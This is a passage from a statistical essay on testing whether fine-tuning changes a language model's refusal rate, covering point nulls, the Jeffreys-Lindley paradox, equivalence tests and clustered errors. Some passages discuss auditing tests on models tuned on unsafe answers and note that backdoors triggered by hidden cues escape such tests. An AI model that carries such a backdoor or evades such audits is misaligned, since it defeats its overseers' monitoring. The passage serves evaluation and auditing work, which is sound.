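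A reward or toxicity score, which a second model assigns to each answer, works in much the same way. The tuned model's expected score is the average over all the answers it might give, weighted by their probabilities. Fine-tuning shifts those probabilities by continuous amounts, so the expected score shifts too.

### Refusal rates

A refusal rate can also vary continuously, even though each response either is a refusal or isn't. Chat services usually sample responses at random, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. Each prompt then has a refusal probability, and the refusal rate is the average of these probabilities over the population of prompts. If the original model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the tuned model might refuse it 30.02% of the time.

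Changes this small are real but very hard to detect. If the overall rate rose from 12% to 12.01%, with a flip rate of 5%, the developer would need about 39 million prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Exact equality is more plausible under deterministic decoding, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. A slight change in the weights then has no effect on an answer unless it changes which token is most probable. Each prompt's refusal probability is 0 or 1, and a mild enough intervention can leave all of these probabilities unchanged.

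Once some prompts have flipped, however, the net change is zero only if the flips balance exactly. Suppose the population consists of a billion equally common prompts, 5% of them flip, and each flip is equally likely to go either way. The probability of an exact tie among the 50 million flips is about 1 in 9,000, and any general tendency towards refusal or compliance would lower it further. A tie is likely only when very few prompts flip. With four flips in the whole population, which is possible for a very rare behaviour, the probability is 3 in 8.

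In the invented example, 5,000 prompts flipped. If a rerun of the original model produced far fewer flips, the two models would clearly behave differently, and the best reason for expecting exactly equal rates would no longer apply. The rates could still be equal, but only by coincidence.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A developer might still hope that training on customer-service conversations leaves the model unchanged on other subjects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned from seven original models for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or treating false claims about baking as true.

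The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the training, through each tuned model and the model it was tuned from. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, and averaged the differences between the two models over the first five tokens. The average difference revealed the subject of the training, whereas it would have been zero if training had left the models unchanged on unrelated text. When the researchers amplified the difference in the model trained on financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks.

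An AI agent with access to these differences and five test prompts identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The models' answers alone were therefore a poor guide to how much had changed.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the shift affected how well the tuned model predicted unrelated text, by replacing the shifted part of its activations with the original model's. In two of the three models they tested this way, the predictions improved, so the shift had been lowering the text's mean log-probability. In the third, they couldn't separate the effect of the shift from the general disruption of replacing activations.

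These results are strongest for narrow training. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left little or no detectable trace. Adding unrelated text to the narrow training data removed most of the trace, and even one unrelated sample for every ten training samples weakened it substantially. In both cases, a change could remain that this method didn't detect. Even a clear trace in the activations doesn't imply a noticeable change in refusals. The evidence makes a change of exactly zero implausible after narrow fine-tuning, but it is compatible with a very small net change.

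### Cases where zero is credible

Physicists often believe their point nulls. Cousins gives the example of the photon's mass, where most of the prior probability is on exactly zero because a well-tested theory predicts it. He thinks statisticians in other fields distrust point nulls because their models lack such laws. No law makes fine-tuning preserve the refusal rate, but an unaltered model has a comparable guarantee, since the same weights define the same probabilities for every answer.

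The simplest case is a rerun of the same model. With random sampling, many answers will differ between the runs, but the underlying refusal probabilities are identical, so the true net change is zero. Moving the model to new hardware should usually give a net change very close to zero, because rounding alters the probabilities slightly but there is usually no reason to expect these changes to favour refusal over compliance.

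A developer can also create a true null with a sham intervention, the counterpart of a placebo. They run the whole fine-tuning procedure with the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, set to zero. Any significant difference must then be a false alarm or result from a fault in the comparison. If much more than 5% of sham interventions give p-values below 0.05, something is wrong with the test.

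Faults in the comparison can make the null false even when the model is the same. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, point out that even if a person has no extrasensory perception, small biases in the experiment will usually keep the success rate from exactly matching chance. In a refusal test, this could happen if the model that labels the answers was updated between the two rounds. Cousins replies that physicists can still test an exact law with an imperfect detector if they calibrate it carefully. A developer can take a similar precaution by labelling both sets of answers together, in random order.

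A null hypothesis of exactly no change is credible, and most useful, when a regulator or customer wants to know whether a provider has swapped the model. On most days the provider changes nothing, so "same model" deserves a substantial prior probability. If it is true, the change is zero on every metric.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this question. They collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models and measured how predictable each text was to an older model, GPT-2. They then compared the distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every level of predictability, this test compares the share of texts below that level in the two samples, then takes the largest gap. It can therefore detect a change in the spread of the scores even when the average stays the same.

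| Comparison | Texts per sample | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two halves of the same model's texts (five models) | 11,000 | 0.008 to 0.015 | 0.23 to 0.90 |
| Texts from different models (four pairs) | 22,000 | 0.18 to 0.52 | below 10⁻²⁹⁴ |
| Mixtures of two models that differ by 1% of the texts | 22,000 | 0.003 to 0.004 | 0.995 to 1.000 |
| Mixtures that differ by 4% or 5% of the texts | 22,000 | 0.015 to 0.020 | 0.019 or less |

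The test gave the right answer for all five true nulls and all four complete swaps. The mixtures imitate a provider that changes the model while someone is collecting the texts, and here the test did not detect a difference of 1%. However, the p-value of 1.000 is suspicious, because even with identical models, independent samples would give a p-value that rounds to 1.000 only about once in 2,000 tests. The mixtures probably had most of their texts in common, so these results don't show how small a replacement the test could detect in texts collected separately.

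The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox applies fully to complete swaps. With 22,000 texts per sample, a gap of about 0.013 is just significant, but the smallest gap between two different models was 14 times as large. A regulator who gets a p-value of 0.04 should therefore conclude that the provider probably did not replace one of these models with another. That conclusion doesn't extend to subtler changes, because a light round of fine-tuning, or a new model that handles a few per cent of the traffic, could easily produce a gap of 0.013.

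### Are point nulls always false?

Many statisticians think a point null is rarely credible. Joseph Berkson pointed out in 1938 that a test of whether data follow a normal curve will practically always reject if the sample is large enough, because no real data follow one exactly. Edwards, Lindman and Savage cited him in 1963 when they wrote that the typical null hypothesis "is known by all concerned to be false from the outset" (quoted in Cousins). John Tukey called it foolish to ask whether the effects of two treatments differ, because they almost always do at some decimal place (quoted in Wijayatunga).

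Casella and Berger (1987), in a comment on *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, accept that a null can be interesting without being believable. A researcher may want to know whether two population means are equal while being fairly sure that they aren't. Casella and Berger doubt that most researchers would give their null hypotheses even a 10% prior probability, and blame the use of 50% for much of the conflict with p-values. In the same discussion, the statistician Joseph Kadane recalled a theory of how often people speak in group discussions. His data rejected it at the one-in-a-million level, yet it looked reasonable when he plotted it against the data. In about 15 years of searching, he had found only one null hypothesis he might seriously believe, which was that an astrologer couldn't identify people with drug problems from their birth dates.

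Casella and Berger also show that a Bayesian analysis can agree with the p-value if the prior gives zero no special weight. They use a normal prior with a standard deviation of two standard errors, and calculate the probability that the true value lies within 0.22 standard errors of zero. At a z of 1.96, this probability is 4.3%, close to the p-value of 5%. But it was only 8.8% before the data, so the data only roughly halved it. The agreement comes mostly from the null's low prior probability, so it doesn't make the p-value strong evidence against the null.

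Jeffreys had a more general reason for putting probability on a single value. In the 1920s, he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch argued that science could not otherwise support general laws. "All ravens are black" says that the proportion of black ravens is exactly 100%. Under a smooth prior, this proportion has zero probability, even after a million black ravens have been observed. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, a cornerstone of Jeffreys's philosophy is that a moderate amount of evidence must be able to justify accepting any clearly stated hypothesis. The physicist Philip Anderson similarly argued that researchers testing for a proposed fifth force of nature should give "no such force" a probability of perhaps one half and share the rest among the possible strengths.

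This is a good reason to test "no change" fairly against the alternative, but not a reason to think that fine-tuning leaves a refusal rate exactly unchanged. After a real update to the weights, the critics are almost certainly right that the rate is not exactly the same. The better defence of the point null is that nobody means it literally. Berger and Delampady give the example of the hypothesis that vitamin C has no effect on the common cold. It surely has some effect, perhaps a minuscule one, and researchers want to know whether that effect is negligible. The 50% probability then applies to a narrow band around zero, which the point null approximates for convenience. A developer can reasonably give a 50% probability to "almost no change".

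### When zero can stand in for "nearly zero"

According to Cousins, the paradox requires the band of negligible changes to be much narrower than the standard error, and the standard error to be much smaller than tau, as in the original derivation. When the band is that narrow, every change inside it predicts practically the same data, so the developer can test either the band or exactly no change and get practically the same result.

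Berger and Delampady calculated how narrow the band has to be. For a z of 1.96, if the band extends no more than 0.22 standard errors on either side of zero, its p-value is at most about a tenth larger than the point's (0.056 instead of 0.05). They conclude that the approximation is reasonable for the Bayes factor if the whole band is no wider than half a standard error, or a quarter on either side of zero.

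If the developer regards any change within ±0.1 percentage points as negligible, the standard error must be at least 0.4 points. With a flip rate of 5%, the test can therefore use at most about 3,100 prompts.

The conflict also requires a minimum sample size. A just-significant result (z = 1.96) favours the point null, with BF01 above 1, only if tau is more than about 6.4 standard errors. With a tau of 5 points, this takes about 830 prompts, so the conflict can occur between about 830 and 3,100 prompts. With a tau of 1 point, it takes about 21,000 prompts, far more than the band allows, so no sample size is both small enough for the point null to be a fair stand-in and large enough for a just-significant result to favour it.

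The table shows, for several bands, the largest permitted sample and the BF01 for a result with z = 1.96 at that sample size. A BF01 below 1 means that the methods never conflict.

| Negligible band | Most prompts | BF01, tau of 5 points | BF01, tau of 1 point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±0.1 points | 3,100 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| ±0.05 points | 12,500 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| ±0.02 points | 78,000 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| ±0.01 points | 310,000 | 18 | 3.7 |

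Even where the methods conflict, the conflict is mild unless the band is extremely narrow. With a band of ±0.1 points and a tau of 5 points, equal prior odds give the null a posterior probability of at most 65%, well below Lindley's 95%.

Whatever the flip rate, tau must be about 26 times the distance from zero to the edge of the band. With the tau of 0.77 points from the developer's earlier runs, the band could be no wider than ±0.03 points, or 30 extra refusals in 100,000 prompts. The quarter-of-a-standard-error rule is somewhat strict for just-significant results. For a z of 1.96, Berger and Delampady give 0.47 standard errors on either side, which would raise the limit for the ±0.1 band from 3,100 to about 11,000 prompts. That is still too few for a tau of 1 point.

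The invented test used 100,000 prompts and has a standard error of 0.071 points, so the point null can approximate only a band of about ±0.018 points. The earlier BF01 of 10, with a tau of 5 points, is therefore a fair answer to whether the refusal rate changed by more than about 0.02 points, but not for a developer who doesn't care about changes below 0.1 points.

### Replacing the point with a narrow curve

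Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox still occurs without a point null, as long as the null's prior is more concentrated around zero than the alternative's. In *Bayes Factors for Peri-Null Hypotheses*, Ly and Wagenmakers (2021) work out the effect of replacing the point null with a narrow distribution around zero, which they call a peri-null.

If both priors are normal, the earlier derivation needs only one change. The null now also allows a spread of true changes. Writing kappa for the standard deviation of that spread, the predicted variance of the estimate under the null rises from SE² to kappa² + SE², and the Bayes factor becomes

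BF01 = √((tau² + SE²)/(kappa² + SE²)) · exp(−½d² · [1/(kappa² + SE²) − 1/(tau² + SE²)]).

A kappa of 0.05 points puts about 95% of the null's probability within ±0.1 points. With a tau of 5 points, and z (measured from exactly zero) held at 1.96, the results are:

| Prompts | BF01, exactly zero | BF01, nearly zero |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 |
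| 1,000,000 | 33 | 66 |
| 100,000,000 | 328 | 100 |

The results for "exactly zero" and "nearly zero" hardly differ up to 10,000 prompts. At 100,000 and a million prompts, the data support "nearly zero" more strongly, because a tiny true change fits the estimate better than no change. In still larger samples, BF01 for "nearly zero" levels off at tau/kappa, which is 100 here, while BF01 for "exactly zero" keeps growing.

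Wagenmakers and Ly are therefore right that a small p-value can accompany strong support for a null without a point mass. But the two results no longer contradict each other, because the p-value is evidence against a change of exactly zero, while the Bayes factor is evidence for a change close to zero. Both are correct if the refusal rate rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The drawback of the narrow curve is that the Bayes factor can stay inconclusive however large the sample gets. If the true change is 0.14 points, a growing sample eventually provides overwhelming evidence against the point null, but BF01 for "nearly zero" settles at about 2. Both hypotheses allow a change of 0.14 points, so even knowing the change exactly wouldn't decide between them. The limit depends only on how much weight each prior gives to that value.

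A band with definite edges avoids this overlap. Berger and Delampady question the paradox's relevance in very large samples, because the point null no longer approximates any fixed band. If the developer tests the band itself, a just-significant estimate in a very large sample lies about 1.6 standard errors outside one of the band's edges. When the prior is about equally dense on both sides of that edge, the probability that the true change lies inside the band is close to the p-value of 0.05, so the two no longer conflict.

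The paradox persists under some priors. Suppose the developer spreads half the prior probability evenly over ±0.1 points and the other half outside the band, with a tau of 5 points. The prior density is then about 60 times higher just inside the band's edge than just outside it, and the same result leaves a 76% probability that the change is negligible. Unlike the posterior in the original paradox, this probability doesn't approach 100% as the sample grows.

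## Testing against the smallest change that matters

Fine-tuning almost never leaves a refusal rate exactly unchanged, so it is more useful to test whether the rate changed by enough to matter. Before the test, the developer declares a margin, the smallest change that would matter. The hypothesis that the true change lies inside this margin is called an interval null.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual frequentist method is an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence against that. The standard version is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests", which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987 in a pharmacology journal. With a margin of ±0.5 percentage points, the invented example works like this:

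1. Suppose the refusal rate really rose by 0.5 points or more. The estimate of 0.14 is at least 5.1 standard errors below that, which has a probability of at most about 2 in 10 million.
2. Suppose instead that the rate fell by 0.5 points or more. The estimate is then at least 9.1 standard errors too high, which is even less probable.
3. If both p-values are below 0.05, conclude that the true change is smaller than the margin. The larger p-value is the one to report.

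Running two tests doesn't double the risk of a false conclusion, because the rate can't have both risen and fallen by half a point.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. Both tests pass when the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, lies entirely inside the margin. The developer's interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.26 points, so the two models are equivalent at a margin of ±0.5 points but not at ±0.2, where the larger of the two p-values is 0.20.

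The ordinary test has already rejected "no change" on the same data. Cousins notes that frequentist tests of a point null are tied to interval estimation, and here the intervals explain both results. The 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.279 points, just excludes zero, and the 90% interval excludes every change of half a point or more. The refusal rate probably rose, but by too little to matter to anyone who chose a margin of ±0.5 points.

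A result can also show neither a significant difference nor equivalence. If the developer had found the same rise with only 288 prompts, the 90% interval would run from about −2.0 to 2.3 points. That range includes both zero and changes four times the margin, so the lack of a significant difference would not show that the models are equivalent.

Wijayatunga also recommends replacing a sharp null with a range of acceptable values, but accepts the null if the confidence interval overlaps that range at all. This rule is too weak because smaller samples give wider intervals, which are more likely to overlap the range. With 288 prompts and an estimated rise of three points, the 95% interval would run from 0.4 to 5.6 points and overlap the ±0.5 margin. The developer would then accept "no change" despite a significant three-point rise, which TOST would not allow.

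### The probability that a change is negligible

A Bayesian can calculate the probability that the true change lies inside the margin, without giving zero any special weight. Suppose the developer uses a normal prior with the tau of 0.77 points from earlier fine-tuning runs. After the data, the plausible changes follow a narrower normal curve centred on 0.139 points with a standard deviation of 0.070. The share of that curve inside the margin is the probability the developer wants:

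| Margin | Larger TOST p-value | Probability inside the margin, before the data | After the data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ±0.1 points | 0.71 | 10% | 29% |
| ±0.2 points | 0.20 | 20% | 81% |
| ±0.3 points | 0.01 | 30% | 99% |
| ±0.5 points | 0.0000002 | 48% | over 99.999% |

With a margin of ±0.2 points, TOST gives a p-value of 0.20 and the Bayesian calculation gives a 19% probability that the change is outside the margin. The methods agree closely because the prior is almost flat over the small range of changes that are plausible given the data.

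For the same reason, tau has little effect here. Raising it from 0.77 to 5 points lowers the probability for the ±0.2 margin only from 81% to 80%, but raises BF01 for the point null from 1.6 to 10.

### Does an interval null dissolve the paradox?

Lovric argues that the only genuine resolution of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox is to replace the point null with an interval of negligible changes. In this argument, the sample grows while the result stays just significant, so the estimate shrinks towards zero and eventually falls deep inside the interval. The Bayes factor in favour of a negligible change then grows without limit, because changes outside the interval fit the data exponentially worse as the sample grows. A frequentist equivalence test also concludes that the change is negligible, so the two approaches no longer conflict.

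With a flip rate of 5%, a just-significant result also passes an equivalence test (TOST) with a margin of ±0.5 points once the sample exceeds about 26,000 prompts. With a margin of ±0.2 points, the sample must exceed about 162,000.

For the real data from the extrasensory-perception experiment, where the two methods gave conflicting results on 104 million trials, Wijayatunga suggests treating any success rate between 49.95% and 50.05% as 50%. The 99% confidence interval, from 50.005% to 50.030%, lies inside that range. The data would pass TOST even with a margin of ±0.03 points, and a Bayesian with a smooth prior would agree that any departure from chance is smaller than that.

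However, Lovric's derivation covers only estimates that shrink towards the centre of the interval. The size of a real change stays the same as the sample grows, and it may be close to the margin. In that case, the two methods can still give different answers if the prior differs greatly between the inside and outside of the margin.

The earlier prior that spreads half its probability evenly inside the margin is an example. With a margin of ±0.2 points and a tau of 5 points for larger changes, it gives a 99% probability that the change in the invented example is negligible, but TOST can't establish equivalence. If the estimate were exactly 0.2 points, the TOST p-value would be 0.5, but the probability of a negligible change would still be 97%.

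Under this prior, the probability of a negligible change falls below 50% once the estimate is 1.85 standard errors above the margin, and this cut-off hardly changes as the sample grows. With a point null and a tau of 5 points, the corresponding cut-off rises from 2.9 standard errors at 100,000 prompts to 3.9 at 100 million. The interval null therefore limits the disagreement to a range of estimates around each edge of the margin, and this range narrows as the standard error shrinks.

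Other authors also find that using an interval as the null only partly solves the problem. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) compares two definitions of a widened null and finds that one leaves the paradox in place while the other eventually removes it. *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* notes that the distortion of the posterior can extend to intervals around zero. The practical lesson for a developer is to avoid a prior that changes abruptly at the margin, unless there is reason to think that the distribution of real changes does too.

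### How many prompts equivalence requires

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, asks how large an evaluation must be to support the claim that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The formula applies equally to fine-tuning:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √(flip rate) / margin)².

The 1.645 is the cut-off for each one-sided test, and the 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing if the true net change is zero. With a flip rate of 5% and a margin of ±0.5 points, the formula gives about 12,400 prompts.

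If fine-tuning changed nothing, 12,400 prompts give only a 60% chance of passing both tests. Each test fails 20% of the time, one when the estimate is too high and the other when it is too low, so at least one fails 40% of the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the sample-size formula, which gives about 17,100 prompts. The same correction increases all of Singh's sample sizes by 39%.

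The requirement also grows if there is a real change, because the test then has to distinguish that change from the margin. Singh points out that it grows without bound as the true change approaches the margin. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need:

| True change | Prompts for a margin of ±0.2 points | Prompts for a margin of ±0.5 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 107,000 | 17,100 |
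| 0.10 points | 309,000 | 20,200 |
| 0.14 points | 859,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.19 points | 31 million | 32,000 |
| 0.20 points | no number is enough | 34,000 |

The developer's 100,000 prompts are plenty for a margin of ±0.5 points. They are slightly too few for ±0.2 points, because the chance of passing would be only about 76% even if nothing had changed. If the refusal rate really rose by 0.14 points, the developer would need more than eight times as many prompts for the ±0.2 margin.

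Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, while doubling the flip rate doubles it. The flip rate has little to do with how difficult the questions are. In Singh's data, compression typically flips 4.8% of answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 14% on MMLU, an easier general-knowledge benchmark, so GPQA requires only about a third as many questions.

The formula also works for continuous metrics, such as mean log-probability or a toxicity score. The variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt replaces the flip rate, and the margin must be in the metric's units. Singh describes this extension but doesn't test it.

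### Equivalence claims about compressed models

Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one benchmark or part of one. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, a sixth of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another sixth from wrong to right.

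Most of the comparisons were too small to settle anything at a margin of ±2 points. Singh separates older models that volunteers compressed from newer ones released by a single company:

| | Comparisons | Equivalent at ±2 points | Significantly different | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older models | 1,398 | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| Newer models | 309 | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

The percentages in each row add up to slightly more than 100, which suggests that about 11 comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent, as in the invented example. Among the newer models, treating a nonsignificant result as proof of equivalence would usually go beyond the evidence.

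In a separate audit, Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. None released the individual answers that an outsider would need to repeat the test.

The audit doesn't show that the claims are false. Eleven of them came with enough detail for Singh to estimate how many questions they needed at ±2 points. Ten had used enough questions under the original formula, and the eleventh had used 1,838 when it needed an estimated 2,010.

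The audit's results depended heavily on the margin. For a time, Singh used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, and five claims seemed to rest on too few questions. Only one did after Singh returned to the preregistered margin of ±2 points.

### A monitoring test with a tolerance

Richter and colleagues built a margin into their auditing test, which compares two models' scores for a behaviour, such as toxicity, on a stream of prompts. The test's null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most a tolerance, ε.

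The test produces an e-value by betting against this hypothesis. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the original model. Each new prompt multiplies the bettor's money by

(1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(tuned model's score)) / exp(ε).

If the models behave identically, the two φ terms cancel on average and the bettor gains nothing. If they differ, φ learns to exploit the difference. Dividing by exp(ε) reduces every payout. The researchers define distance as the largest average difference that any permitted network could find. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the bettor can't expect a profit. The test reports a change once an initial $1 has grown to $20, the usual threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms.

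Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero, so that any change counted. They fine-tuned three chat models on unsafe answers, saved ten versions of each along the way, and used an automated service to score toxicity. A few hundred prompts were often enough to detect the change. Even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected it within 2,000 prompts almost 80% of the time.

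The false-alarm experiment compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the text. The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.05. With only 24 repetitions per model, a rate below 0.05 means at most one false alarm per model, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than the experiment.

They then tried two ways of choosing ε, both based on differences that an auditor might already accept:

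- **Toxicity.** The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks. Their strictest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between the original model's toxicity scores under two different sampling settings, including a higher temperature, which makes answers more random. At this tolerance, the test detected all five tuned models every time. The loosest, 0.076, was the distance to a version of Llama 3 tuned to refuse less.
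- **Translation.** Here the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3's translation scores with simple prompts and with prompts that included worked examples. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

As the toxicity tolerance rose towards a model's true distance from the original, detections became rarer, as they should. One model gave three false alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerances, above the 5% limit. The researchers put the probability of this at 8.6% at most, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms. The probability of three or more is about 12%, so the result is weak evidence of a fault in the test.

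The distance is harder to interpret than a change in percentage points. For two of the fine-tuned models, the estimated distance kept rising as the network trained on more data, until the data ran out. Refusals are simpler because each answer scores 0 or 1, so the distance is proportional to the net change in refusals.

A tolerance ε based on ordinary variation can also differ from one based on consequences. If changing the temperature already makes a model noticeably more toxic, an ε based on temperature permits the same increase from fine-tuning.

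For a regulator, the choice of test also determines who has the burden of proof. Under this test, the model counts as unchanged until there is strong evidence that it has moved beyond the tolerance, so a short audit with no alarm is only weak evidence that it has not. TOST requires the provider to show that the change is within the tolerance, which makes it more suitable for certifying an updated model.

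### Reporting the tightest bound

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) avoids fixing a margin. The study asked language models whether someone had altered their internal computation, and compared their answers with and without such an alteration. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model's report ranks a random altered run above a random unaltered one, where 50% is chance.

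Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 50.07%. The sample was so large that the confidence interval for a related measure excluded chance. But Ferrara had argued that exactly 50% would be the wrong value to test against, because with so many trials, an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant.

Ferrara reported the smallest equivalence margin at which the data would pass two one-sided tests (TOST). The advantage over chance was below 0.11 percentage points at the 0.05 level and below 0.15 at the 0.0001 level. An advantage that small would be of no use to a monitoring system.

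The bound accounts only for sampling error under one way of scoring the answers, in which Ferrara dropped any pair with an unreadable answer. Counting unreadable answers as reports of no change would have moved the related measure by 32 times its original value and reversed its sign.

The developer's tightest bound is 0.26 points, the endpoint of the 90% interval that is farther from zero. Reporting this number lets readers judge the result by their own margins. It also prevents the developer from choosing a margin of ±0.3 after seeing the data and presenting it as a standard the model happened to meet.

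### How wide a margin should be

Lovric leaves the margin to subject-matter experts, but argues that it has a direct scientific meaning and that the width of a prior does not. This helps when colleagues disagree, because they can discuss a margin in terms of how many extra refusals customers would tolerate, whereas a disagreement about tau concerns changes that nobody has yet observed. But the verdict still depends on the margin chosen, since the invented result passes at ±0.26 points and fails at ±0.25.

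A margin that suits one purpose may be far too wide for another. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. They set a margin of ±10 percentage points in advance because their benchmark defines its difficulty levels to within ten points. On 900 matched puzzles, McNemar's test found significant differences for four of 12 models. The largest difference was 4.8 points, and all four models passed TOST.

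That margin is reasonable for deciding whether the two versions of the benchmark are about equally hard, but it would be too wide for a company choosing a model for Korean customers. The published p-values imply a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the 4.8-point difference, so that model would fail an equivalence test with a margin of ±5 points.

The same problem is more serious for safety. A net change of 0.14 percentage points means 1,400 responses in every million. That change is trivial if the responses are only slightly more formal in tone, but it may not be if they help someone cause serious harm. A single margin for every behaviour would therefore be too strict for some and dangerously loose for others.

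Increases and decreases may also need different limits. A rise in refusals annoys customers, while a fall may mean the model now complies with harmful requests. The developer could accept any change between a fall of 0.1 points and a rise of 0.5. The invented result would pass because its 90% interval lies inside that range. For dangerous answers, only an increase matters, so one of the two tests is enough.

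In the earlier example of dangerous instructions, where 11 of 12 flips were from safe to dangerous, the net change of 0.01 points has a 90% interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.016. The change would easily pass the test with a margin of ±0.5 points, or even ±0.02, because the whole interval lies inside the margin. Yet a service that answers ten million similar prompts a day would give between about 400 and 1,600 additional dangerous answers each day.

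The developer can set a better margin by first deciding how much harm is acceptable. If the limit is 100 new dangerous answers a day, the margin is one in 100,000 prompts, or 0.001 percentage points. At rates this low, counting new dangerous answers directly is better than relying on a normal approximation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts with no new dangerous answers.

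Targeted prompts can reduce that number greatly. Suppose one user prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and dangerous answers occur only on those prompts. The service then receives 10,000 such requests a day, and 100 new dangerous answers would be 1% of them. Testing about 300 representative dangerous requests and finding no new failures would establish the same limit.

This calculation counts new failures and ignores dangerous answers that fine-tuning removed. That is usually the safer choice for severe harms, because refusing one dangerous request doesn't undo the harm from answering another. But the calculation can't rule out behaviour that the test prompts never trigger. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. TOST has the same limitation at any margin.

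## Why more prompts do not always mean more evidence

The equivalence tests, like every earlier calculation, treat the developer's 100,000 prompts as 100,000 independent observations. If some prompts are closely related, the standard error of 0.071 points may be too small, which would make both the p-value and the Bayes factor wrong. Jeffreys suggested that a conflict between the two methods in a large sample might mean the test was badly formulated, and wrote, in a passage Cousins quotes, that "internal correlation should be suspected and tested".

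### Many prompts from few templates

Safety benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts because their creators generate the prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose the developer's 100,000 prompts come from 1,000 templates with 100 variants each, and the variants of one template are the same refund request with different names and products. If fine-tuning makes the model refuse one variant, it will probably refuse some of the others too, so another variant adds less information than a new kind of request would.

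The design effect measures how much this raises the variance of the estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two variants of the same template. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The standard error grows by the square root of that, from 0.071 to 0.17 points. This lowers z from 1.98 to 0.81 and raises the p-value from 0.048 to 0.42.

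Even a correlation of 0.05 means here that the true net changes of different templates vary with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. That could happen if a tenth of the templates moved by about 16 points, some towards refusal and some away from it, while the rest hardly changed.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. For 100,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.05, it depends heavily on the number of templates:

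| Templates | Variants of each | Effective sample size | z |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 69,000 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16,800 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.28 |

Writing more variants can't make up for a shortage of templates. With 1,000 templates and this correlation, the effective sample size can never exceed 20,000, which is the number of templates divided by the correlation. The two methods also no longer conflict. With 1,000 templates and a tau of 5 points, BF01 is about 21 instead of 10, which favours the null more strongly, and the p-value of 0.42 gives no reason to reject it.

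### Measuring the effect of related prompts

The developer doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied a method from the social sciences, clustered standard errors, to language-model benchmarks. For a paired comparison, it works like this:

1. Subtract the average score from each prompt's score of +1, 0 or −1.
2. Add up the results within each template.
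3. Square the template totals and add them together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

If the flips within each template mostly cancel, the totals are small and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they mostly go the same way, the totals are large.

Miller compared the clustered and ordinary standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks:

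| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 DROP questions are only as informative as about 1,000 independent ones.

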